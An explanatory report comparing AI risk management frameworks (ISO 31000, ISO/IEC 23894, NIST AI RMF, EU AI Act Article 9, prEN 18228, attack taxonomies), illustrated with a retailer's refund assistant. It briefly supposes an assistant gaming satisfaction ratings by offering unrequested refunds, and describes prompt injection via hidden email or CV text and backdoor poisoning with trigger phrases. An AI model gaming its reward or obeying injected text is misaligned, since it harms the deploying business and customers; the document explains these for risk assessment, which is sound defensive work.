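# Risk management frameworks for AI systems: how they treat data poisoning, prompt injection, bias and emergent behaviour

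## What AI risk management is and what makes some risks specific to AI

Risk management is how an organisation identifies what could upset its plans, judges how much that matters and decides what to do about it. AI risk management applies this process to systems that learn their behaviour from data, such as credit-scoring models, chatbots and AI agents, which pursue a goal by taking actions through software tools. Governments and standards bodies publish frameworks for it, and several of these build on ISO 31000. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, wrote that document for any organisation and any kind of risk.

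The word "risk" has two meanings in this field. *Risk management* (2018), the text of ISO 31000, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad. Most AI frameworks use a narrower meaning, the probability of a harmful event combined with its severity. The difference matters when the harm falls on people outside the organisation. For example, a lender may meet every sales target while its model unfairly rejects applicants. This unfairness is a risk to the lender under ISO's definition only if the lender's objectives include treating applicants fairly or obeying the law, whereas the narrower definition counts the harm regardless of who suffers it.

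Most of what follows uses the example of a retailer that puts an AI assistant on its customer-service desk. The assistant is built on a large language model, a system that developers train on a great deal of text and then train further to follow instructions. It reads incoming email, which anyone can send, searches a document store that holds the returns policy and product manuals, and can issue refunds through the payment system. Another company, the provider, developed the model. The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

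### The ISO 31000 process

The process begins with scope, context and criteria. The retailer decides which system to assess and describes its context. ISO counts law, technology, contracts and the expectations of outsiders as external context, and staff skills, data and information systems as internal context. The retailer then sets criteria based on the amount and type of risk that top management will let the organisation take. These include acceptance criteria, which state how much residual risk (the risk that remains after treatment) is tolerable and who may accept it. The retailer should write the criteria down before anyone estimates the risk, because a team that sees the estimate first can usually persuade itself that the risk is tolerable.

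The next step is to identify risks. ISO's vocabulary splits a risk into a source, a possible event, its consequences and their likelihood. For the retailer, one source is an assistant that reads strangers' email and can pay out money. The event is a refund that nobody was owed, and the consequence is the loss. An event can also be something expected that fails to happen, as when a customer writes that a battery caught fire and the assistant alerts no one. The UK government's guidance, *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, updated in June 2025, follows ISO closely and tells organisations to identify risks whether or not they directly control the sources. The retailer does not control how the provider trained the model, but the resulting risks still belong on its list.

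In the analysis step, the organisation gives each risk a level based on how likely the event is and how bad its consequences would be. ISO uses "likelihood" to include both measured frequencies and considered judgements expressed in words. The organisation then evaluates the risk by comparing its level with the criteria, which probably allow a clumsy but harmless reply but rule out an unlimited run of false refunds.

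For risks that call for action, the organisation chooses a treatment. ISO 31000 offers seven options, which an organisation can combine:

- Avoid the risk by not starting, or not continuing, the activity: the retailer leaves all refunds to its staff.
- Take or increase the risk to pursue an opportunity: the retailer lets the assistant answer at night, when no staff are on duty, because customers want quick replies.
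- Remove the risk source: the retailer clears customer-written notes out of the document store, so that no outsider's text reaches the assistant that way.
- Change the likelihood: a filter screens incoming email for text that looks like an instruction to the assistant.
- Change the consequences: the payment system blocks refunds above a set amount until a person approves them.
- Share the risk: the retailer buys insurance, or signs a contract under which the provider bears part of any loss.
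- Retain the risk by informed decision: a named manager accepts that some replies will be polite and useless.

*The Orange Book Management of Risk* lists six of these options, omitting removal of the risk's source. In practice, that option is often unavailable for AI systems too. For example, the false-refund risk comes from the assistant reading strangers' email, which is its job.

A treatment plan should record why the organisation chose the option, who is accountable for it, what resources it needs, when it is due and which indicators would show that it works. The indicators matter because the measures, which ISO calls controls, "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect", according to a note to ISO's definition. The organisation therefore monitors and reviews before, during and after treatment, then records and reports the results. The usual record is a risk register,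 which lists each risk with its estimate, owner, controls and residual level. The organisation also communicates with and consults the people affected at every step.

ISO and the UK guidance both stress that these steps are iterative. If the provider replaces the model with a new version, the retailer has to go back to identification or an earlier step.

ISO 31000 is guidance, and ISO states that organisations cannot use it for certification. The 2018 edition is still current. A third edition is at the committee-draft stage, and the comment period has closed.

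### Why AI strains the process

These steps suit ordinary software fairly well, because a programmer wrote the rules, a colleague can read them, and the same input generally gives the same output. A good deal of real software fits that description less well, since it can be old, tangled and badly understood. AI systems depart from the description in four ways, and each makes some step of the process harder.

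The behaviour of AI systems comes from data. In a conventional refund program, "refund if the customer returns the item within thirty days" is a line of code that an engineer can change if it is wrong. A language model has no such line, because its behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights that training adjusted little by little until the output looked right. The source of a risk may therefore be a dataset that the deployer has never seen. The available repairs (more training, extra instructions or a filter around the model) change the behaviour only indirectly, and any of them may change other behaviour too.

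Instructions and data also share one input channel. Databases once had a similar problem, where text an attacker typed into a web form could run as a command. Engineers solved it by sending commands and data to the database separately. Language models have no dependable equivalent. The retailer's instructions, the customer's email and the pages from the document store all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Developers can mark which part is which and train the model to give the marked instructions priority, but this learned tendency can fail. For risk identification, this means that every text the assistant reads is a possible source of commands.

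A language model's answers can also vary between runs. The model normally picks each token at random from a set of weighted candidates, so the same email can get a refund on one run and a refusal on the next. Reducing the randomness only partly helps, because a trivial change of wording can still change the answer. A passed test therefore shows only a sample of the model's possible behaviour. If an error affects one email in a thousand, a test on a hundred emails will miss it about nine times in ten.

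The last difficulty is that nobody can fully specify or inspect an AI system. Nobody can turn an aim like "Answer customers helpfully and fairly" into a complete list of correct outputs to test against. Researchers can trace parts of a model's computation, but they can't work out everything it would do by reading its weights. A risk register lists only the risks somebody thought of, and the people compiling one for an AI system have less information to work from. One of ISO's principles is that risk management should explicitly account for the limits of its information, and for AI those limits strongly affect the risk estimate.

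Some AI systems have only some of these properties. A credit-scoring formula may have twenty coefficients learned from data, but it takes no instructions, gives the same score for the same inputs, and fits on a page. Risk management is hardest for systems like the retailer's assistant.

### Attacks and faults

Data poisoning and prompt injection require an attacker. Bias and emergent behaviour can arise while everyone involved means well.

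Data poisoning is tampering with the data a model learns from so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. An attacker might plant web pages that a provider will collect for training, or slip examples into the smaller datasets that organisations use to adapt a model. Sometimes the attacker just wants to make the model worse. A subtler aim is to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. Suppose the retailer trained its assistant further on past email exchanges. A dishonest employee could add some in which customers who use a certain odd phrase always get their money back. Ordinary tests would not reveal the problem because they would not contain the phrase.

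Prompt injection is text that makes a language model act against the intent of its developer or user. It is direct when the attacker types it into the system as a user, and indirect when it arrives in content that the model reads, such as a web page or an email. One line in an email, written in white text on a white background, might be enough to make an assistant refund the sender's last five orders. The text is data poisoning instead if the model learns from it. A hostile page in the document store is an injection if the assistant only reads it, though some authors call that poisoning too.

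Bias means systematic differences in how a system treats people or groups. Many of these differences are harmless or even required. For example, the assistant should treat a customer with a receipt differently from one without. Bias is "unwanted" when nothing justifies the difference, such as when people who write imperfect English get fewer refunds for the same complaint. The cause may be past staff decisions in the training data, or too few examples from some groups.

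Emergent behaviour is behaviour that nobody designed or foresaw and that appears with scale, training, tools or interaction. For example, if developers trained the assistant to raise customers' satisfaction ratings, it might start offering refunds to customers who had only asked about a delivery date, because refunds please people. The category is awkward because it depends on what people expected. Once someone has described a behaviour and others know to look for it, it becomes an ordinary entry in the risk register.

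The presence of an attacker matters most when estimating likelihood. The retailer can use a sample of normal email to estimate fairly well how often the assistant treats a group unfairly, as long as future email resembles the sample. The sample is much less useful for estimating how often an injection will succeed, because an attacker can search for wording that works and then send it a thousand times. The categories sometimes overlap, since an attacker can use poisoning to create a bias, or use injection to exploit a weakness that emerged in training.

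### Four kinds of document

The documents that deal with these risks do different jobs, and much confusion comes from comparing them as though they were rivals.

Process guidance describes the steps and their order. ISO/IEC 23894 is an example. According to the OECD's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2026), it mirrors the clauses of ISO 31000 and adds guidance on AI. A management-system standard covers the organisation's policies, roles, reviews and audits, which keep the process going. ISO/IEC 42001 is such a standard for AI, and an organisation can seek certification against it.

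A control catalogue is a list of measures to choose from at the treatment step. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a large one for information systems, SP 800-53, and is now writing control overlays, which are versions of the catalogue for particular kinds of AI system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* sets out five planned use cases: generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of developers. The retailer's assistant would come under single agents. The overlays aim to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so a retailer worried about unfair refusals will need controls from another source.

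A threat taxonomy classifies the ways to attack a system, for use in the identification step. The overlays draw on NIST AI 100-2e2025, a taxonomy that sorts attacks on machine learning by criteria such as the attacker's goal, knowledge and access. The retailer can use a taxonomy to check whether it has missed a type of attack, but it still has to work out how likely the attack is against its own assistant and how much loss it will tolerate.

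### "Super Intelligence" in US documents

On 20 October 2026, NIST changed the overlays' title, replacing "Securing AI Systems" with "Super Intelligence Systems". The change followed an executive order of 29 September, which told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order covers correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, and defines the new term using the existing statutory definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond the human level, but a federal document about "SI systems" may concern only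 a model that forecasts demand for a product.

The legal meaning may still change. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. That period ended on 28 November, and Giella's article of 6 December still gives the borrowed definition. For now, the order mostly affects vocabulary, and Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, treats the change as a terminology problem for governance programmes.

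NIST left its earlier publications unchanged, so the old and new names are both in use, which makes it harder to assemble a set of references. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that has since been retitled, still lists the agency's framework as the AI Risk Management Framework. A draft that the agency announced in NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) includes "super intelligence" with cybersecurity, privacy and supply chains among the technology risks that an enterprise should manage together. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", so a company that deals with both the federal and California governments will need both terms in its glossary.

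## How the main frameworks set out the risk management process

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the international guidance ISO/IEC 23894 and Article 9 of the EU's AI Act all use the basic cycle of ISO 31000. They differ on whose harm counts and who may decide that the remaining risk is acceptable, so two careful teams using different frameworks can reach opposite decisions about the same system.

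### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) on 26 January 2023, for voluntary use by any organisation that develops, deploys or uses AI. The framework has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Ankura's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* counts 19 categories and 72 subcategories within them. Each subcategory describes an outcome, such as a documented decision or a working shutdown procedure. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) says that the subcategories are not a checklist and that an organisation can take the functions in any order. NIST expects most users to start with Map after putting Govern in place.

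Govern concerns the whole organisation. The retailer keeps an inventory of its AI systems, assigns and trains the people responsible, decides how it will retire a system safely, and prepares for the failure of a supplier's model. Under Govern 2.3, executive leadership takes responsibility for risk decisions, so the team that built the email assistant should not approve its refund limit alone.

Map establishes the context of one system. The retailer records what the assistant is for, who will use it, the limits of its knowledge and how staff will oversee it. It also records its risk tolerance (Map 1.5) and examines components from other companies, including the provider's model. Estimation begins in this function too, because Map 5.1 calls for the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, based on past use, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. Map ends with a first decision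 on whether to go ahead. This is the easiest point for the retailer to consider whether an assistant that reads strangers' email needs to be able to pay out money.

Measure covers testing before deployment and regularly afterwards. The retailer chooses metrics for its most significant risks first, and brings in assessors who did not build the system. Safety, security, privacy and fairness each have a subcategory. Under Measure 1.1, the organisation also records the risks that it "will not – or cannot" measure, which is sensible because unforeseen behaviour has no metric. Under Measure 2.6, the nearest thing to a pass mark, the organisation shows that the system is safe and that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance".

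Treatment comes under Manage. Several of its subcategories direct the choice:

- Manage 1.2 has the organisation rank treatments by "impact, likelihood, and available resources or methods".
- Manage 1.3 lists the options as "mitigating, transferring, avoiding, or accepting". ISO's separate options of removing a risk's source, changing its likelihood and changing its consequences all become "mitigating".
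- Manage 1.4 calls for a record of the residual risks that buyers and end users of the system will bear.
- Manage 2.4 calls for the means, and the assigned responsibility, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that departs from its intended use. At the retailer, somebody has to be able to cut the assistant off from the payment system on a Sunday night.

NIST also publishes a Playbook of suggested actions for each subcategory. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the US privacy group EPIC, extracts the actions for the Manage function. One is to mark in the response plan which residual risks the organisation has accepted, transferred or barely mitigated. This is useful because a register that lists risks only as "treated" does not distinguish strong controls from weak ones.

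Each organisation sets and documents its own risk tolerance under Map 1.5, so a company with a high tolerance can meet the test in Measure 2.6 with a poor system. Manage 1.2 also allows an organisation to give a risk lower priority because it is short of money. NIST designed the framework for organisations that want to manage their risks well, and it does little to make others do so.

NIST is revising its AI Risk Management Framework. It reports that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, told it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That instruction covers Govern 3, which gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility". Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, mentions none of the listed subjects, so it is harder to predict whether it will change. Measure 2.12 concerns environmental impact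 but doesn't mention climate.

NIST's main page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*, offers version 1.0 with a notice that a revision is under way, so version 1.0 is still the current version in December 2026. Several websites describe an "AI RMF 2.0" as already published, but NIST's own pages do not support them. NIST has extended version 1.0 with profiles, which adapt the framework to a technology or sector. It issued a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for one on critical infrastructure in April 2026.

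### ISO/IEC 23894

ISO and its counterpart for electrical standards, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), published ISO/IEC 23894 in February 2023. Readers need to use it with ISO 31000, because some clauses contain only a single sentence stating that the ISO 31000 guidance applies.

Clause 4 of ISO/IEC 23894 adds guidance to five of ISO 31000's eight principles and nothing to the other three (that risk management should be integrated, structured and customised). On including stakeholders, it notes that people affected by automated decisions can help define fairness and recognise bias. On responding to change, it points out that some AI systems keep learning after release, and that customers' expectations and the law also change. Using the best available information is difficult because the historical record is short, so the standard says developers should follow how people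 use their systems and users should keep records over the system's whole life. If a contract or intellectual property prevents a provider from seeing how customers use its model, the provider should treat this missing information as an input to the risk process.

The principle on human and cultural factors has an added warning about systems that interact with existing social patterns, for example by making outcomes less equitable. For continual improvement, organisations should monitor failures elsewhere and new research, and account for newly discovered risks in their own process.

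Clause 5 covers the organisation that runs the process. The governing body, such as a board of directors, sets the overall risk appetite and delegates identification, assessment and treatment to management. Top management should set aside specialist resources and consider publishing a commitment on AI risk. The clause also extends the list of external factors to consider. The most practical addition is contracts, because a system that keeps learning may stop behaving as its seller promised a customer, and a developer that borrows training or test data needs to know who owns it.

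Clause 6 covers the risk management process. When identifying risks, the organisation lists what it could lose, as well as what individuals and communities could lose. When analysing them, it separates consequences for the business from those for individuals and for society. When treating them, if the available options cannot reduce a risk to an acceptable level, it weighs the residual risk against the benefits. Three annexes cover common objectives, risk sources and how the process maps onto a system's life cycle.

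The 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 23894 is still the only one. European standards bodies adopted it as a European standard on 21 February 2024, according to Genorma's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024). This adoption does not mean that a company following the standard is presumed to comply with the AI Act.

### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies risk treatment options to whole categories of AI. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) describes the Act's bans as risk avoidance, its rules for high-risk systems as risk reduction, and its decision to leave most other systems alone as risk acceptance. Article 9, one of the rules for high-risk systems, requires providers to run a risk management system throughout each system's life cycle.

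Whether a system is high-risk depends on Article 6 of the Act. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) stresses that no technical standard settles the question. The retailer's email assistant is probably not high-risk, because Annex III of the Act does not list customer-service refunds. It does list recruitment, so a tool that ranks applicants for jobs in the retailer's shops would normally be high-risk. The company that provides the tool has the duties in Article 9. The retailer would take on those duties if it put its own name on the tool. It would also have them if it used its email assistant to rank job applications, because the Act treats whoever gives an AI system a high-risk purpose as its provider.

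The provider first identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination, that the system poses when customers use it as intended. It estimates and evaluates these risks for both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. After release, it evaluates further risks that appear in monitoring data. It then adopts targeted measures, taking into account how they interact with the Act's other requirements. For instance, more logging helps people oversee a system but also creates more personal data to protect.

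Article 9(3) limits these requirements to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. Recording foreseeable risks that nobody can reasonably mitigate still seems wise, since the provider must judge the system's overall residual risk, though a provider might read the limit as permission to leave them out of its file. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which turns Article 9 into a questionnaire for hiring tools, includes a question about such risks.

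ISO 31000 leaves its treatment options unranked, but Article 9(5) puts measures in an order:

1. The provider eliminates or reduces risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible.
2. For risks that it cannot eliminate, it adds mitigation and control measures where appropriate.
3. It gives deployers the information they need and, where appropriate, training.

If the ranking tool marks down people who have taken a career break, the provider should first retrain the model or change its inputs to stop this. If some of the effect remains, the provider can add a check that sends suspicious rankings to a person. It should also warn the retailer's recruiters and show them how to read the affected applications. Design changes come first because they work even when a recruiter forgets the training. Insurance is an accepted way to share risk under ISO 31000, but it isn't part of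 this sequence because it doesn't help the rejected applicant.

Providers must also test the system before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined in advance. The residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, must be "judged to be acceptable". The Act does not specify who makes this judgement, but in practice the provider makes it first, and a market surveillance authority may disagree later.

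### From hazard to risk control in prEN 18228

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards committees, are writing a standard, prEN 18228, that would turn Article 9 into a working procedure. The May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), takes its method from product safety and some of its vocabulary from the standard for medical devices.

Under the draft, top management adopts a policy for setting acceptance criteria. The provider then sets criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk. It also examines the system's intended purpose, its foreseeable misuse and the characteristics that could make it dangerous, and uses these to trace a chain from hazard to risk scenario to hazardous situation to harm. For the ranking tool, the hazard might be a pattern learned from past hiring, in which managers passed over people with career breaks. In the risk scenario,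 the tool ranks a well-qualified returning mother near the bottom. The hazardous situation arises when the recruiter reads only the top twenty applications. The harm is that she loses a fair chance at the job.

Breaking the path into steps shows where a control could interrupt it. For instance, retraining addresses the hazard, while requiring recruiters to also read a random sample from lower down the list addresses the hazardous situation.

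The provider next estimates the probability and severity of the harm and compares the result with its criteria. The draft then covers testing and a hierarchy of risk controls. The provider verifies that each control is in place and evaluates the risk that remains. It then checks that it has covered everything and evaluates the overall residual risk. Information gathered after release feeds back into the process.

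The draft defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" to include intentional misuse and misuse that comes from interaction with other AI systems. This seems to cover an applicant who hides an instruction in a CV telling the tool to rank it first, so a provider would have trouble arguing that prompt injection is outside its responsibility. The draft also tells providers to consider the "state of the art", which it defines as generally accepted good practice, not necessarily the latest experimental research. This is a demanding benchmark in a mature field, but accepted good practice against prompt injection still lets some attacks through, so meeting the benchmark is weaker evidence that a provider has controlled the risk.

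### The European timetable

Article 9 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The high-risk requirements, including Article 9, will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as toys, the date is 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay gives the standards committee time to finish.

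The enquiry on prEN 18228, in which national standards bodies comment and vote on the draft, opened on 7 May 2026. Finland took comments until 9 July, according to SFS's *Ehdotuksen tiedot* (2026), and Germany until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). No result had appeared by early December. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *AI Risk Management* gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date.

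CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an exceptional measure for AI standards that lets the committees skip the usual formal vote after a successful enquiry, which could shorten the remaining work. They would then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version of the standard.

Publication alone would not give providers legal protection either, because the European Commission first reviews whether a standard reflects the Act, as its *General FAQ* explains. If satisfied, it publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, and a provider that follows the standard is then presumed to conform with the requirements it covers. A companion standard on quality management, EN 18286, is already out, according to Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official quality portal. If prEN 18228 appears on the listed date,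 about eight months will remain for the Commission's review and for providers to adopt it. A provider of hiring tools would be unwise to wait, and can start from the text of Article 9 and the draft.

### Whose risk, and whose decision

| | AI RMF 1.0 | ISO/IEC 23894 | Article 9 and prEN 18228 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose risk counts | Individuals, organisations and society | The organisation's objectives, with guidance to consider individuals and society | People's health, safety and fundamental rights |
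| Who must act | Any organisation that chooses to use it | Any organisation that chooses to use it | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Article 9 will be binding; the standard will stay voluntary |
| Who decides what is acceptable | The organisation, through its risk tolerance | The governing body sets the appetite and management applies it | The provider, subject to challenge by the authorities |

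The difference in whose risk counts has the largest practical effect. If the ranking tool's provider, like the lender described earlier, counts only threats to its own objectives, the event it records is a lawsuit or a lost customer. Rejected applicants rarely learn the reason, so the provider rates that event as unlikely and records a small risk. Under prEN 18228, the event is the unfair rejection itself, which may happen every week. The gap between the two estimates for the same flaw widens as the harm becomes harder to detect.

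A company therefore cannot simply relabel an ISO-style risk register for the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC states that the draft is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations", so a provider that also wants to manage its own losses needs a second risk estimate. The AI RMF lists harm to the organisation and harm to others together, but the organisation decides how to weigh one against the other.

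A contract can make the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 23894 binding between two companies, but only the AI Act imposes fines. Most providers that fail to meet its risk management duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

### Should the standard set acceptable levels?

prEN 18228 requires providers to set objective acceptance criteria but gives no acceptable levels. There is a respectable case for this. The standard has to serve exam-marking software as well as border control, and no single figure could suit both. The medical-device standard, ISO 14971, also leaves the levels to manufacturers. Article 9 limits the provider's freedom in another way, since a lenient criterion does not cancel the duty to design out risks as far as technically feasible.

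Standards committees are also poorly placed to decide how much discrimination a society should tolerate in hiring, because that is a political question. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a complaint that standards bodies need not publicly disclose information about the people who write these standards. *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, by the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), through which employers, unions and civil society groups advise the EU, says that standards should remain technical tools and keep out of workers' rights. That position would be hard to reconcile with a committee of engineers setting a tolerable error rate for hiring tools.

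But the decision then goes to the company that profits from a lenient answer. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which providers and deployers choose a method of quantification that makes their systems look less risky. They mainly worry that companies will escape the high-risk category, but a provider that sets its own acceptance criteria has much the same incentive. Gasiola and colleagues also point out that the Commission has offered no specific method for calculating risk, from its 2021 impact assessment to its 2025 guidelines.

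The problem remains even if the criteria must be "objective". Suppose 2% of applicants have taken a career break and the ranking tool wrongly rejects 5% of them. The provider can report that this error affects one in a thousand applicants, or one in twenty applicants who have taken a career break. Both figures are objective, but the tool meets a criterion of "fewer than one in five hundred" only if the provider uses the first.

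The medical precedent is also weaker than it looks, because independent bodies inspect most medical devices above the lowest risk class before sale, whereas the provider of a hiring tool normally checks its own conformity with the AI Act. If the Official Journal cites prEN 18228, an authority may also have to justify objecting to a provider's criteria when the provider followed the recognised procedure.

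CEN and CENELEC are probably right to keep numerical limits out of a standard this broad, but the case for having no public limits is much weaker. The Commission or a sector regulator could set limits for particular uses, starting with those, such as hiring, where providers assess themselves. It could also specify the group over which a provider must calculate its error rate.

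## How AI-specific risks are identified

All of these frameworks need a list of what could go wrong with a particular system. Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2023), an identical national edition of the ISO/IEC guidance, divides the work of producing it into five tasks: identifying the organisation's assets and their value, the sources of risk, the events and outcomes that could follow, the existing controls, and the consequences. Teams usually consult published lists of risks and attacks, and their choice of list affects which risks they find. If the retailer used only a security list, it would probably prepare well for thieves but overlook the customers whom its email assistant treats badly.

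### From an inventory to risk scenarios

Identification starts with an inventory of the system's parts and of everything it can reach. If the retailer has trained the assistant further on past email exchanges, its inventory might look like this:

| Item | What the retailer records |
|---|---|
| Models | The provider's language model, its version, and the retailer's further training |
| Datasets | The past email exchanges; the returns policy, manuals and customer notes in the document store |
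| Prompts | The standing instructions to the assistant, and who can edit them |
| Tools | Email, document search, order lookup, the payment system |
| Permissions | Read any customer's orders; refund any order without approval |
| Suppliers | The model's provider, the payment company, the host of the document store |

Permissions are the easiest item to get wrong. An engineer who connected the payment system in a hurry may have used a credential that also allows changes to customers' bank details. The assistant's normal behaviour would not reveal this, so somebody has to check the credential itself.

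Identifying the risks in a dataset requires people who know its history. ISO/IEC (2023) recommends asking stakeholders how an organisation collected its data and which people the data represent poorly. For example, a customer-service employee might remember that staff refused almost every claim for three months during a stock shortage, and that emails from that period are in the training set.

Risk identification produces a list of risk scenarios, each with a source, an event and a consequence. "Prompt injection" alone is too vague an entry for anyone to estimate its likelihood or the harm it would do. A usable entry would be "hidden text in an email makes a retailer's AI assistant refund the sender's last five orders, and the retailer loses the money." If hidden text could also make the assistant reveal another customer's address, the retailer needs a second entry, because that harm falls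 on the customer and a cap on refunds would not prevent it.

### Lists of risk sources and harms

Annex B of ISO/IEC 23894 sorts risks by where they come from. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, a summary by the American National Standards Institute, gives its seven headings, which the retailer could apply as follows:

- Complexity of environment: customers can write about anything, in any language.
- Lack of transparency and explainability: staff cannot tell a customer why the assistant refused a claim.
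- Level of automation: refunds go out before any employee sees them.
- Machine learning: the assistant learned from past decisions, including bad ones.
- System hardware issues: a server fails during the Christmas returns rush.
- System life cycle issues: the provider replaces the model.
- Technology readiness: few companies have long experience of letting such systems handle money.

Annex A lists eleven objectives, including fairness, safety, privacy and security. A team can combine the two annexes by considering how each source of risk could affect each objective. Pairing level of automation with safety points to the customer whose battery caught fire and whose email no employee reads. Pairing machine learning with fairness points to the customers who get fewer refunds because their English is imperfect. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, an academic taxonomy with similar headings, separates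 sources that raise ethical questions, such as the degree of automation, from those that affect reliability, such as hardware. This distinction helps a team decide whom to invite, since an engineer who knows the servers well may not know how customers experience a refusal.

NIST's profile for generative AI, AI 600-1, is organised mainly by type of harm. It lists twelve risks in alphabetical order. Five concern what a model produces: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; confabulation (false statements presented confidently); dangerous, violent or hateful content; obscene, degrading or abusive content; and damage to information integrity, such as disinformation. The other seven are data privacy, environmental impacts, harmful bias or homogenisation, human-AI configuration (which includes relying on a system too much), information security, intellectual property,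 and value chain and component integration.

The profile lists data poisoning and prompt injection under information security and bias as a separate risk, but has no entry for unforeseen behaviour. Some of the twelve risks are remote for the retailer. For example, nobody is likely to ask its returns assistant for weapons advice, though a general-purpose model might still give it. Confabulation is much more pressing, because the retailer may have to honour a generous returns policy that its assistant invents.

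### Lists of attacks

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is the most systematic of the security lists. NIST first published it in January 2024 and added an index of attacks in the 2025 edition. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) separates predictive systems, such as credit scoring, from generative ones, then classifies attacks by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

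The index groups attacks on generative systems under five headings. Three are the attacker's usual aims in computer security, which are to disrupt the service (availability), make it produce wrong results (integrity) or extract information (privacy). The fourth is misuse, which covers attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and the fifth is attacks through the supply chain. Indirect prompt injection has the identifier NISTAML.015 and appears under availability, integrity and privacy. A retailer that had thought only of false refunds, an integrity problem, would therefore also find that an email could stall the assistant (availability) or make it disclose other people's orders (privacy).

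A team can decide which attacks are realistic by considering what an attacker would be able to do. For predictive systems, Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities, including control of the training data, control of the source code and the ability to send queries. Backdoor poisoning usually requires control of both the training data and the inputs that the finished system receives. To attack the ranking tool for job applicants this way, someone would have to plant an odd phrase in the past CVs and then get the same phrase into a new one, so the provider can work out who is able to do both.

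The attacker's knowledge ranges from "white-box", meaning full knowledge of the system, to "black-box", meaning little or none. Most people who email the retailer are at the black-box end. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind because they need only the access that ordinary users have. A former employee who remembers the assistant's instructions would be somewhere in between.

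The taxonomy excludes faults that occur without an attacker, such as inaccuracy, and conventional attacks on the computers that run the model.

On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102 E2026. The draft focuses on attacks on AI agents and gives them a separate index, which should suit the retailer's assistant better than the general one. The draft is open for comment until 18 December, so the March 2025 edition is still the current final version.

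ISO/IEC (2026) published ISO/IEC 27090, a standard on attacks against AI systems, on 14 October. According to IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), an independent commentary, the standard covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, with about a page on each that describes the attack, its consequences and ways to detect and mitigate it. An annex maps attacks to life-cycle stages and assets, so a team can look up the threats to any item in its inventory, such as a training set. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community that publishes security guidance, credits its free guide, the *AI Exchange*, with shaping the standard. The guide groups threats by whether the attacker gets in through crafted inputs, the development environment or the running system.

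IsecT criticises ISO/IEC 27090 for largely disregarding insider threats and accidents, such as design flaws and bugs. It also points out that the standard covers attacks that worry the system's owner but omits threats to users and third parties. A company could therefore follow the standard carefully and still not list the risk that its system will wrongly turn a customer away.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS organises attacks into "tactics", the attacker's successive aims, such as getting access, and "techniques", the ways to achieve them. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 release contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. It also added a maturity level for each technique, based on the evidence behind it. "Feasible", for instance, means the technique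 has worked in a research or academic setting. A small team can use the levels to deal with the best-established attacks first.

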